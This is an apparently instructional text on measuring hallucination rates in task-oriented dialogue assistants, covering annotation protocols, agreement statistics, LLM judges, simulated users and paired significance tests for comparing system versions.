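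That question has another drawback, which is that the answer is "no" for both contradictions and unsupported additions. Annotators of the restaurant assistant could answer two questions instead:

1. Does anything in the reply conflict with the conversation or the search results?
2. Does the reply state anything that neither of them supports?

After each "yes", annotators should copy the words at fault and, for a contradiction, the part of the context that conflicts with them. If two annotators disagree, the copied text shows whether they read the reply differently or whether one of them missed something.

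Annotators also need rules for common borderline cases. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed rules for a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on legal complaints. If the user can resolve the problem without a lawyer, according to the context, "You must seek a lawyer" is a hallucination, but "You may seek a lawyer" is a suggestion. Annotators must flag any phone number or address that is missing from the context, even if it is correct. The national consumer helpline is an exception because the designers require the chatbot to mention it.

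Rules like these make labels more consistent, but they also change what the rate measures. The same instructions define a hallucination as something that contradicts the context, but a correct phone number does not contradict the context. The count therefore includes some kinds of unsupported content as well as contradictions.

### Allowing "cannot tell"

Anaokar and colleagues had annotators check passages that an automatic detector had flagged. The annotators answered "yes" if the passage was a hallucination, "no" if it wasn't, and "unknown" if it was ambiguous. They were instructed to use "unknown" sparingly.

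A third answer is useful because annotators who are forced to choose will guess, and nobody can later separate the guesses from the confident answers. In the restaurant example, an annotator might be unable to tell which restaurant "it" refers to. A claim about Kestrel's garden doesn't call for the third answer, because the annotator can see that nothing in the context supports it.

Uncertain answers can greatly affect the rate. Suppose annotators judge 1,000 replies and answer "yes" for 30, "no" for 930 and "cannot tell" for 40.

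| Treatment of "cannot tell" | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Count as "no" | 3.0% |
| Leave out | 3.1% |
| Count as "yes" | 7.0% |

Evaluators should choose one treatment before they see the labels and publish the number of uncertain answers, so that readers can calculate the others.

### Training, numbers of judges and disagreements

Annotator training works best when it reveals where the instructions are unclear. For *DiaHalu*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had language models produce 1,103 dialogues, 210 of them task-oriented. Each annotator first labelled about 50 dialogues of each type. The annotators then discussed their disagreements with outside experts and wrote down what each label covered before labelling the rest. The annotators for *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional-support systems that use software tools, had a two-hour training session with guidelines, example dialogues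 and scoring criteria.

Having more annotators label each item can correct careless mistakes. If each annotator is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right 94% of the time and a majority of five 97%. But mistakes are not independent when the question itself is ambiguous, and adding annotators won't resolve an ambiguity such as what "cigarette" means.

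Having more judges label each conversation also leaves less time to label other conversations. Ren and colleagues compromised by having three people label the first 200 dialogues in AuthenHallu and one person label the other 200, so half of the labels behind their 31.4% hallucination rate depend on one person's judgement.

When annotators disagreed, Ren and colleagues let the lead annotator decide, Mickus and colleagues took the majority answer, and Chen and colleagues used discussion and voting. With any of these methods, it makes sense to keep the original answers, because a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a five-to-nothing vote but is much weaker evidence for it.

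### A worked protocol: DialFork

Burdisso and colleagues ran a study to check whether DialFork's altered dialogues went wrong in the intended way and at the intended turn. Thirty volunteers who had not helped build the dataset judged 428 conversations from five tasks, of which 342 were altered and 86 were sound. Seventy of the conversations went to two or three volunteers each, for a total of 526 judgments. The median time per conversation was 1.4 minutes.

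The screen showed the workflow as numbered steps in plain language. Annotators judged only the assistant, and its exact wording didn't matter. Most worked on a single task so that they had only one workflow to learn.

Each conversation went through three steps, and annotators could not change an answer after moving on.

Annotators rated how well the assistant followed the workflow, from 0 to 100, before they knew whether the dialogue had been altered, so they could not look for a particular fault. For the three types of alteration that break the workflow, the average rating was 14 when the problem began at the first turn, and 19, 41 and 58 for the later starting points. Sound dialogues averaged 94. Ratings varied less when the assistant had only a conflicting constraint, such as confirming every detail, because it still completed the steps.

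**Checking for a specific fault.** The software then described an extra instruction that the assistant had supposedly received. Annotators said whether the assistant carried it out ("yes", "partly" or "no") and, if it did, clicked on the first turn where this happened. They confirmed the true instruction in 91% of altered dialogues.

Annotators may agree with almost any description, so the researchers gave false instructions for all the sound dialogues and about a fifth of the altered ones. Annotators confirmed only 8% of the false instructions on sound dialogues but 45% on altered ones, because a real fault can resemble the description of a different one. People are evidently better at noticing a fault than at naming its type, so the counts of each type call for more caution than the total.

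Before the software revealed where the problem began, annotators clicked on the correct turn in 67% of the confirmed cases and came within one turn of it in 77%. When they missed, they nearly always chose a later turn, probably because the intended and altered workflows sometimes share their next step.

Finally, the software showed annotators the turn where it had inserted the instruction, and they judged whether the assistant had followed the workflow until then. This check helps identify dialogues that were already faulty before the alteration. The assistant had followed or mostly followed the workflow in 95% of cases.

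Several other precautions are easy to copy. No annotator saw two versions of the same dialogue, since the shared opening would have let them compare the two. The server sent the browser each piece of information only when a step required it, so annotators could not find the answer in the page's code. Burdisso and colleagues also decided in advance to exclude anyone who confirmed more than half of the false instructions on sound dialogues, but nobody did.

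Annotators saw the true answer after every conversation, which could have taught them to recognise the alterations. To check, the researchers divided each person's work into thirds. Confirmation of false instructions fell from 33% to 17%, but annotators did not get better at finding the starting turn. They seem to have become more careful without learning the pattern.

Evaluators of a real system cannot copy the second step exactly, because nobody knows in advance what the assistant did wrong. But they can mix in some sound dialogues and some with known faults to measure how often annotators raise false alarms or miss problems. They also need to choose a cut-off to convert 0-to-100 ratings into a hallucination rate. Four in five of the conversations in DialFork's study were altered, so the annotators had good reason to expect faults. People who read hundreds of sound conversations in a row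 may be less alert.

### Users and outsiders as judges

DialFork's annotators were outsiders who read the conversations afterwards. Users can also judge their own conversations. They know what they meant and may later find out whether the information was right, but they often can't see the database. Outsiders can see it, and they have more time to check.

Comparing hallucination rates is risky when participants judged some conversations and outsiders judged others. Wang and colleagues found a higher rate in conversations with people than in those with simulated users, but the people judged their own conversations, while outsiders judged the simulated ones.

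Wang and colleagues suggest that people asked for specific details the assistants didn't know, such as weather forecasts and web addresses. If so, the users' behaviour caused the difference. But someone who wants a web address is also more likely to notice that it doesn't work than an outsider reading the conversation. The paper reports that human users are "more likely to detect hallucinations", which depends on how well the judges notice hallucinations as well as how often the assistants produce them.

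Longer replies may also have contributed. Assistants averaged 1,308 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn with people and 496 with simulated users, so each turn with a person had 2.6 times as much text that could contain a mistake.

Elsewhere in the study, simulated users gave the variety of the suggestions they received about recipes an average of 1.59 on a scale from 0 to 2, while outside annotators gave the same conversations 0.65. To separate the effect of the judges from that of the users, outside annotators would also have to label a sample of the conversations that had human users.

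### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way, but it can be misleading when hallucinations are rare. Two people who answer "no" to nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never find the same hallucination. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

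Suppose that two annotators, Ana and Ben, each judge the same 1,000 replies and each label 2% of them as hallucinations.

| | Ben: hallucination | Ben: no hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: hallucination** | 10 | 10 |
| **Ana: no hallucination** | 10 | 970 |

They agree on 980 replies, or 98%. If each had chosen 2% of the replies at random, they would both have said "hallucination" 0.02 × 0.02 of the time and both said "no hallucination" 0.98 × 0.98 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.9608, and

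κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

If half of the replies had been hallucinations, the same 98% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.96. The lower figure is still fair, because Ana and Ben agreed on only ten of the 30 replies that at least one of them flagged.

Kappa is also hard to interpret without the underlying counts. When Braggaar and colleagues selected papers for their review, two people agreed on 51 of 64 (80%), but their kappa was 0.491, almost the same as Ana and Ben's.

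Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. For each item, it calculates the share of pairs of annotators who agree. If two of three annotators say "hallucination" and one doesn't, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. The average of these scores is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is calculated from how often the whole group uses each label, and the rest of the formula is the same.

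Ren and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.591 and Chen and colleagues report 0.884, but the two are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues calculated theirs after annotators had discussed and corrected inconsistent labels, so it may partly measure the effect of the discussion. Kappa is more informative when it is calculated from labels that annotators gave independently.

Because kappa can be low when one answer dominates, Burdisso and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 for their yes-or-no questions. AC1 defines chance agreement differently, as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of items labelled as hallucinations. For Ana and Ben, chance agreement is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.039, and AC1 is 0.98.

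The same labels therefore have a kappa of 0.49 and an AC1 of 0.98. AC1 may be a reasonable choice if both answers are equally important, but someone who wants to count rare hallucinations needs to know whether annotators find the same ones. A direct measure of this is

2 × replies both flagged / (replies Ana flagged + replies Ben flagged)

which is 20 / 40, or 50%. It is the same calculation as the F1 score, with one annotator's labels as the reference. Ren and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.738 between pairs of their annotators.

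### Language models as judges

A language model can label far more conversations than people can, but its labels need checking against human labels. A sound procedure is to use some of the human labels to choose the model and its instructions, then test the model on others. The model's agreement with people should be compared with people's agreement with each other.

To choose a model to judge the rest of DialFork, Burdisso and colleagues tried 13 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning setting on three of the five tasks that people had annotated. They excluded Gemma4-31B, the model that had written the dialogues, even though it agreed best with people. Of the remaining combinations, they chose the one that agreed best, which was Qwen3.6-35B given the same questions as the human annotators. They call this judge "calibrated", but they did not train it or adjust its scores.

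On the two remaining tasks, Qwen agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. On whether the assistant carried out the instruction, Qwen's AC1 with the annotators was 0.71, compared with 0.59 between annotators. But only 25 conversations in this test had several annotators, and the 95% confidence interval for agreement between annotators runs from 0.28 to 0.86. We therefore can't conclude that Qwen agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other.

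Burdisso and colleagues then ran the judge on all 36,278 dialogues.

| | People, 428 dialogues | Language model, all dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of sound dialogues | 94 | 97 |
| True instructions confirmed | 91% | 84% |
| False instructions confirmed on sound dialogues | 8% | 2% |
| Starting turn found, within one turn | 77% | 84% |

The model missed more real faults than people did but raised fewer false alarms. It had the most trouble when the assistant switched to a closely related workflow, such as searching for a hotel instead of booking one, or when the assistant completed every step despite a conflicting constraint. Without hints, it rated a sound dialogue above an altered one 96% of the time.

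Agreement in other recent studies depends heavily on the question asked. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation that isn't limited to set tasks, gave the judges separate written criteria for each item.

| Study | Question | Kappa, model and people | Kappa between people |
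|---|---|---|---|
| *When Patients Cut In* | Did the agent ask a particular question? | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| *When Patients Cut In* | Did it cover the required information? | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| *Audio MultiChallenge* | Does the reply meet the criteria for this item? | 0.77–0.87 | Not given |
| *ToolTurns* | Did the agent complete the task? | 0.68 | Not given |
| *ToolTurns* | How good was the dialogue? | 0.53 | Not given |
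| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Which system is more satisfying? | 0.34 | 0.19 |

(The 0.53 is a weighted kappa, which treats near misses on a scale as partial agreement.)

In the last row, the models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, but this mostly shows how subjective the question was. The models also rarely answered "about the same". One chose it for 0.6% of pairs and the other for 7.4%, compared with 22% of human ratings. An evaluator who offers a model the answer "cannot tell" should check that the model uses it.

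In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. The model agreed more with the human verdict on turns where the people agreed more with each other. A test that keeps only the unanimous turns would therefore overestimate how well a model judges the rest.

High raw agreement between a model and people can also mean little. Wang and colleagues found that people agreed with 96.5% of GPT-4o's judgments of whether the assistants' suggestions were useful. But GPT-4o gave about 99% of conversations the highest of three ratings, so a program that always gave that rating might have agreed with people just as often.

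The agreement in *ATOD* (2026), a test of task-oriented systems that manage several goals, is stronger evidence, but still limited. One of the paper's authors reviewed 2,880 of a model's decisions and agreed with 94.0% of them. Agreement fell to 81.6% on whether the system's unprompted suggestions were beneficial. Reviewing a decision is easier than making one independently, and the reviewer may have accepted some answers they would not have given themselves.

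Judging hallucinations directly seems harder than checking whether an agent asked a question. The best of six open models that Ren and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0.64 against the final human labels. Most of the models did worse when given the earlier exchange as context. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Anaokar and colleagues' detector, which ran on the small Llama 3.1 8B model, found 81% of the hallucinations in each conversation on average, but only 55% of the passages it flagged were hallucinations. An evaluator can use these two figures, called recall and precision, to correct a count:

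estimated hallucinations = passages flagged × precision / recall

For this detector, 100 flagged passages would correspond to about 68 hallucinations (100 × 0.55 / 0.81). The correction works only if precision and recall stay about the same. Anaokar and colleagues measured them on a basic version of their chatbot, then used the detector to count hallucinations in four improved versions as well. If an improved version hallucinates less but triggers just as many false alarms, a smaller share of the flagged passages will be real hallucinations, and the corrected count will be too high.

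## Comparing rates between versions of a system

Developers often measure hallucination to find out whether a change, such as a new prompt or a different model, has helped. A fair comparison needs the same inputs for every version, the same definition of a fault, and a detector that works equally well on all versions. It also needs enough data, because a difference of one percentage point can easily be due to chance when hallucinations are rare.

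### Three prompts and a failing database

When a search fails, a language model used as a booking assistant has nothing to report and may invent a restaurant. *When the Database Fails* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan, 2026) tested whether better prompts prevent this. It paired the first user message from each of 400 MultiWOZ dialogues with one of four database results, with 100 messages per result.

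| Database result | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| A valid result | Answer from it |
| No matches | Say so and offer to relax the request |
| A result from the wrong domain | Notice the mismatch and check with the user |
| A timeout or server error | Apologise and ask the user to try again |

Six open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered every message with three different prompts. The "Naive" prompt gave the model the database result without special instructions. The "Inform" prompt told the model not to hallucinate and to admit failures. The "Guided-Retry" prompt explained how to handle each kind of failure and forbade invented names, booking references and confirmations. Text-matching rules then flagged responses that reported something the database hadn't returned.

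The study tested every prompt on the same messages and failures, so none could do better by getting easier ones. Using one message per dialogue also avoids the clustering of errors within a conversation. But the study covers only opening turns, so it doesn't measure what happens after a user replies to the apology.

The hallucination rate, averaged over the six models, was 30.5% with Naive, 20.6% with Inform and 15.3% with Guided-Retry. On SGD, a collection of dialogues from 20 domains, the rates were 20.9%, 14.0% and 12.2%.

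### What the 30.5% includes

Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues define their rate as the share of failure turns with a fabricated result. But the published numbers add up only if the denominator also includes the turns where the database worked, on which no model hallucinated.

| MultiWOZ, average of six models | Naive | Guided-Retry |
|---|---|---|
| No matches | 34.3% | 26.3% |
| Wrong domain | 47.8% | 20.8% |
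| Timeout or server error | 39.7% | 14.2% |
| Valid result | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all four rows | 30.5% | 15.3% |
| Average of the three failures | 40.6% | 20.4% |

The rates for single models also suggest that the denominator is 400 turns. Gemma-2, for example, had a rate of 12.5% with Naive, which is exactly 50 of 400 turns. It can't be a share of the 300 failure turns, because 12.5% of 300 is 37.5, which isn't a whole number of turns.

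The correction multiplies both figures by 4/3, so the prompt still halves the rate, but the absolute level rises a lot. With the plain prompt, these models invented something in about 40% of failures, not 30%. Under Guided-Retry, the paper's range of 6–37%, depending on the model, becomes about 7–49% when only failure turns are counted.

Neither 30.5% nor 40.6% is an estimate of how often users would see a hallucination, because the researchers chose how many searches would fail. If one search in twenty fails in real use, and the models hallucinate on 40.6% of those and stay accurate on the rest, users would see a hallucination in about 2% of all searches.

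The averages also hide cases where Guided-Retry, the best prompt overall, did worse than another prompt. A conference poster by Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues reports that when an SGD search had no matches, the hallucination rate was 18% with Guided-Retry and 13% with Inform. One model, Phi-3, hallucinated more on SGD with Guided-Retry (37.0%) than with Naive (32.2%).

### Testing a difference on matched items

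When two versions answer the same items, the usual test for a yes-or-no outcome is McNemar's. It ignores every item on which both versions hallucinated or neither did. Write b for the number of items on which only the first version hallucinated and c for the number on which only the second did. If the versions are equally good, each of these b + c items is as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is

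p = 2 × P(at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses)

with a maximum of 1. A small p means that equally good versions would rarely produce such a lopsided split.

Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every model when they compare Guided-Retry with Naive, and the poster gives the same result for both datasets. That can't be right for Gemma-2's hallucination rate on SGD, which fell from 7.2% to 5.8%, or from 29 turns to 23. The number of turns the new prompt fixed (b) must exceed the number it spoiled (c) by six. The p-value is lowest when b = 6 and c = 0, and even then it is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. If the new prompt fixed 16 turns and spoiled 10, p would be 0.33.

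The main finding doesn't depend on Gemma-2. With DeepSeek-R1, the number of MultiWOZ turns with hallucinations fell from 151 to 23, a drop far too large to be due to chance. But a low p-value can come from a rise as well as a drop. If the result for Phi-3 on SGD is significant, it is evidence that the new prompt made that model worse.

### When people find what the software misses

The same study's second measure counts "false commitments", such as an invented booking reference. Software checked every response for these, and nine people judged a sample of 60 responses without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The software's counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages.

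| Prompt | Software, MultiWOZ | Software, SGD | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9 of 2,400 | 8 of 2,400 | 4 of 21 |
| Inform | 11 of 2,400 | 10 of 2,400 | 2 of 19 |
| Guided-Retry | 2 of 2,400 | 4 of 2,400 | 0 of 20 |

With the plain prompt, people found false commitments in 19% of responses (4 of 21), and the software found them in 0.4%. The people saw only failure turns, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the software's rate would be 0.5% even if all nine of its MultiWOZ cases were on the 1,800 failure turns. Chance doesn't explain it either, since the 95% confidence interval for the people's rate is about 8% to 40%.

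The automatic measure and the human labels both rank the Guided-Retry prompt best, but the software found the most false commitments with Inform, on both datasets, and people found the most with Naive. These numbers are too small to establish any ranking, since even 4 of 21 against 0 of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.11. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the human labels support the validity of the automatic measure, partly on the grounds that both rank the prompts the same way.

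The annotators agreed well with each other (kappa of 0.77), but that doesn't measure how well they agreed with the software. Part of the gap between the human and software results arises because people also counted claims about a specific database result, whereas the software looked only for booking language. The question people answered is therefore closer to the study's main hallucination measure, which the researchers didn't check against human labels. A proper validation would compare the human and software labels for each of the 60 responses.

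A detector that misses many faults can still rank versions correctly if it misses the same share in each. However, new prompts change a model's wording, and text-matching rules depend on wording. Suppose two versions both invent a result in 20% of failures. The rules catch 90% of the first version's inventions, which are blunt ("I've booked Kestrel for you"), but only 45% of the second version's, which are less direct. The measured rates would be 18% and 9%, so the second version would appear twice as good when the true rates are equal. There is no evidence that this happened in the database study, but ruling it out would require human labels for a sample from each version.

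### How much Baidu's three rates can tell us

Zhang and colleagues report that the telephone agent's hallucination rate was 0% for the full system, 1.30% for Direct-SFT, which writes freely, and 2.08% for w/o-CoT, which picks a letter without reasoning. They give no sample size for these rates.

If all three samples were the same size, the smallest size that fits the percentages is 384, with 0, 5 and 8 hallucinations. This size is inferred, not published. A sample size of 385 also fits, as do many larger ones. If the sizes differed, the two variants could have had one hallucination each, in 77 and 48 outputs respectively. The calculations below assume 384 outputs per sample.

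The textbook confidence interval for a rate p from n outputs is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 0% its width is zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the system never hallucinates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula is also too narrow for small samples in general. In their simulations with 100 items, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

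(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Version | Assumed count | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 of 384 | 0% | 0–1.0% |
| Direct-SFT | 5 of 384 | 1.30% | 0.6–3.0% |
| w/o-CoT | 8 of 384 | 2.08% | 1.1–4.1% |

On this assumption, the full system could still give an unlisted reply about once every 100 turns. With 400,000 daily calls, that would be thousands of invalid outputs a day.

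Zhang and colleagues don't publish the per-item results that McNemar's test needs, so the alternative is Fisher's exact test, which treats the samples as independent. For 5 against 8 cases, p is about 0.58, which is no real evidence that one variant hallucinates more than the other. For the full system, p is about 0.06 against Direct-SFT and 0.008 against w/o-CoT. The annotators applied a different criterion to Direct-SFT, so only the comparison with w/o-CoT is like for like. If the assumed sample size is right, the full system probably gives fewer invalid answers than w/o-CoT.

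### How many items a comparison needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of shared items needed to tell apart two rates, p₁ and p₂:

N = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The correlation ρ is high when the versions tend to fail on the same items and zero for separate samples.

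| Rates to tell apart | Separate samples (ρ = 0) | Shared items with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30% and 2.08% | about 4,300 per version | about 2,200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 per version | about 230 |

Testing both versions on the same items makes the comparison more precise because differences in item difficulty affect both versions. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard of language models, Kotawala found that this pairing reduced the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15. Hallucinations in dialogue may be less correlated between versions than the leaderboard's answers are between models, so a small pilot should first estimate the correlation.

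Many online calculators give the sample size needed for separate samples, and multiplying it by (1 − ρ) to allow for pairing can give too small a number. In Kotawala's worked example, doing this with three of five common tools gave 515 items, when the correct number was 1,028.

These figures also hold only if the items are independent, so several turns from one dialogue don't count as several items. Kotawala found that allowing for questions grouped by subject on one leaderboard raised the number of neighbouring ranks that the data couldn't separate from four of nine to six.

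### Shared histories and separate conversations

The simplest way to test every version on the same items is to record some conversations, cut each one off before a system turn, and have every version generate the next reply. This allows paired tests and removes chance differences in what users say to each version.

Replaying recorded conversations can't show how a new version copes with its own mistakes, because the next recorded user message may not fit its reply. Suppose the recorded assistant offered Kestrel and the user answered, "Yes, book it." If the new version asks about food instead, that answer makes no sense. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about replaying real sessions with a new agent. The recording shows what the user wanted, but it doesn't determine the right user response to a different reply.

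Letting each version hold its own conversations solves that problem, but the versions then face different situations. A version that asks good questions early may reach the difficult booking stage more often, and so have more chances to hallucinate. A compromise is to give every agent the same opening and let each continue from there, as *ReIn* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) does to study recovery from errors.

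### Simulated users who make things up

When versions are tested in separate conversations, researchers usually have another language model play the user. Changing that model can change the result even if the assistant stays the same. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one assistant, GPT-5.5, with seven simulated users on 375 customer-service tasks, and its average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a range of nearly nine points for GPT-4o with four simulated users. A difference of a few points between two versions therefore means little if they were tested with different simulated users.

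Simulated users also hallucinate. In one of Jain and Sandhu's conversations, the user said it was turning off Airplane Mode on its phone but never did. If the assistant replies, "Now that Airplane Mode is off, try again," its statement is consistent with the conversation but conflicts with the phone's state. An annotator who sees only the device data would blame the assistant for the user's false claim.

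The most common fault, giving information before the assistant asks for it, is harder to notice because it hardly changed how often the assistant succeeded. But in successful conversations with such users, the assistant made about one fewer tool call on average, so it had fewer results to misreport. Filtering out failed conversations doesn't solve the problem, since 24.4% of successful ones contained some breach of the user's instructions.

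User simulators' error rates vary widely. *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sekulić, Terragni et al., 2024) found that the simulated user hallucinated in 73% of dialogues with one simulator and 36% with the paper's own. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) reports errors in 40% of simulated retail conversations and critical errors in 12%. In its telephone-support domain, where the software limits what the user can do, the rates were 16% and 6%.

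Some recent simulators make far fewer errors. Annotators for *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found critical user errors in only 4 of 194 conversations, and a manual review for *AppWorld-UL* (2026) judged 4 of 312 user replies incorrect. Error rates depend on both the task and the method. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same model, simulating the user, failed in 137 of 500 workflows with a basic method and in 34 with an improved one. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so it caused almost none of those failures.

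An error that affects all versions equally does less harm to a comparison than one that favours a particular version. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told a simulated user to excuse one agent's mistakes and praise its work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, yet none of four existing methods for checking simulators detected the bias. Evaluators should be especially careful when the simulator and one of the versions come from the same model family, since language models sometimes prefer their own output.

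Simulators may also make tasks easier for the agent than real users do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators, which tended to be more cooperative and to supply more detail. The researchers suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

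### Versions that refuse or say less

A version that declines more requests can have a lower hallucination rate per response without being more reliable when it answers. Suppose that version A answers 100 requests and gets a fact wrong in 10 of them, while version B declines 50, answers 50 and gets a fact wrong in 5. B's rate per response is 5%, half of A's, but both versions get a fact wrong in 10% of the requests they answer.

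Declining a request can be a fault or the right response, depending on the request. If no restaurant matches, for example, the system should say so. Zhou, Sun and colleagues point out that a single pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a correct refusal from a failed task, so their survey gave users a separate answer option for requests that the rules didn't allow.

The database study contains a possible example of a version that says less. Its "user friction" score for a response is

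min(2H + F + S, 3)

where H is 1 for a hallucination, F is 1 for a false commitment and S is 1 if the assistant doesn't acknowledge the failure. For Gemma-2 on MultiWOZ, Guided-Retry reduced hallucinations from 12.5% to 6.8%, but average friction rose from 0.29 to 0.41. The software found no false commitments in either case, so subtracting 2H leaves S, which rose from about 4% to 27% of turns.

If the scores are accurate, the new prompt made Gemma-2 invent less but also admit fewer failures. The apparent drop in admitted failures may instead come from the scoring software, which searches for apologetic words. Guided-Retry tells the model to ask the user to confirm when a result comes from the wrong domain, and the search could miss those requests. The study's measure of appropriate actions improved for Gemma-2, from 65.8% to 75.0%, although it relies on keywords too. Without the friction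 score and the measure of appropriate actions, a reader would see only the fall in hallucinations.

### A procedure for comparing two versions

The following steps avoid most of these problems.

1. Collect shared contexts, each from a different conversation. Give every version the same history, search results and list of permitted replies, and decide in advance how many contexts will involve a failed search.
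2. Save the raw outputs, before any fallback or repair.
3. Put the outputs into one form. If a version answers with a letter, replace it with the sentence it stands for. If a version writes freely, match its sentence to the permitted reply with the same meaning, if there is one. Keep invalid letters as they are.
4. Apply both tests to every output, without telling the annotators which version wrote it. They should also record refusals and whether the reply was a good one.
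5. Choose one main measure before seeing the results, then use McNemar's test and report an interval for the difference.
6. Let each version hold its own conversations, with more than one simulated user and a smaller group of real people, to see whether the ranking changes.

In this invented example, the restaurant assistant has two versions. "Writer" composes its own replies, and "Picker" chooses replies from the list. Annotators judge both on the same 500 contexts.

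| | Writer | Picker |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the context only | 10 | 35 |
| Not permitted only | 30 | 5 |
| Both faults | 5 | 0 |
| Neither fault | 455 | 460 |

From these counts and the overlap between the versions, the evaluator can calculate every rate and test.

| Measure | Writer | Picker | Only Writer / only Picker | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the context | 3.0% | 7.0% | 7 / 27 | 0.0008 |
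| Not permitted | 7.0% | 1.0% | 32 / 2 | < 0.0001 |
| Either fault | 9.0% | 8.0% | 30 / 25 | 0.59 |
| Good reply | 80.0% | 75.0% | 60 / 35 | 0.01 |

Writer has a lower rate of contradictions, and Picker has a lower rate of replies that were not permitted. Both differences are well beyond chance. The two versions are practically tied on the combined definition that Zhang and colleagues use.

If the evaluator had followed Baidu's approach and checked Writer for contradictions but Picker only against the list, it would have published rates of 3.0% for Writer and 1.0% for Picker. Picker would have looked better, although it contradicts the user or the database more than twice as often as Writer.

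For matched items, an approximate 95% interval for the difference between two rates is

(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

For contradictions, b = 7, c = 27 and n = 500, so Picker's rate is 4.0 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.7 to 6.3. For either fault, Writer's rate is 1.0 point higher, but the interval runs from 1.9 points lower to 3.9 points higher. The versions may still differ on that measure, but 500 contexts are too few to tell.

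The developers might prefer Picker if an unlisted reply would crash the telephone software, but Writer's lower rate of contradictions probably matters more if users act on what they hear about prices and availability. Before rejecting Writer, the developers should read its 35 unlisted replies, since some may be sensible answers that belong on the list.

A published comparison should include at least:

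- the number of contexts, where they came from and how many involved a failed search
- the test applied to each version, and whether the annotators saw raw or repaired outputs
- counts for each fault separately and for both together, along with refusals and good replies
- the number of items on which only one of the versions failed
- the detector's accuracy on human-labelled outputs from each version
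- the model and instructions behind any simulated user, and how often it broke them
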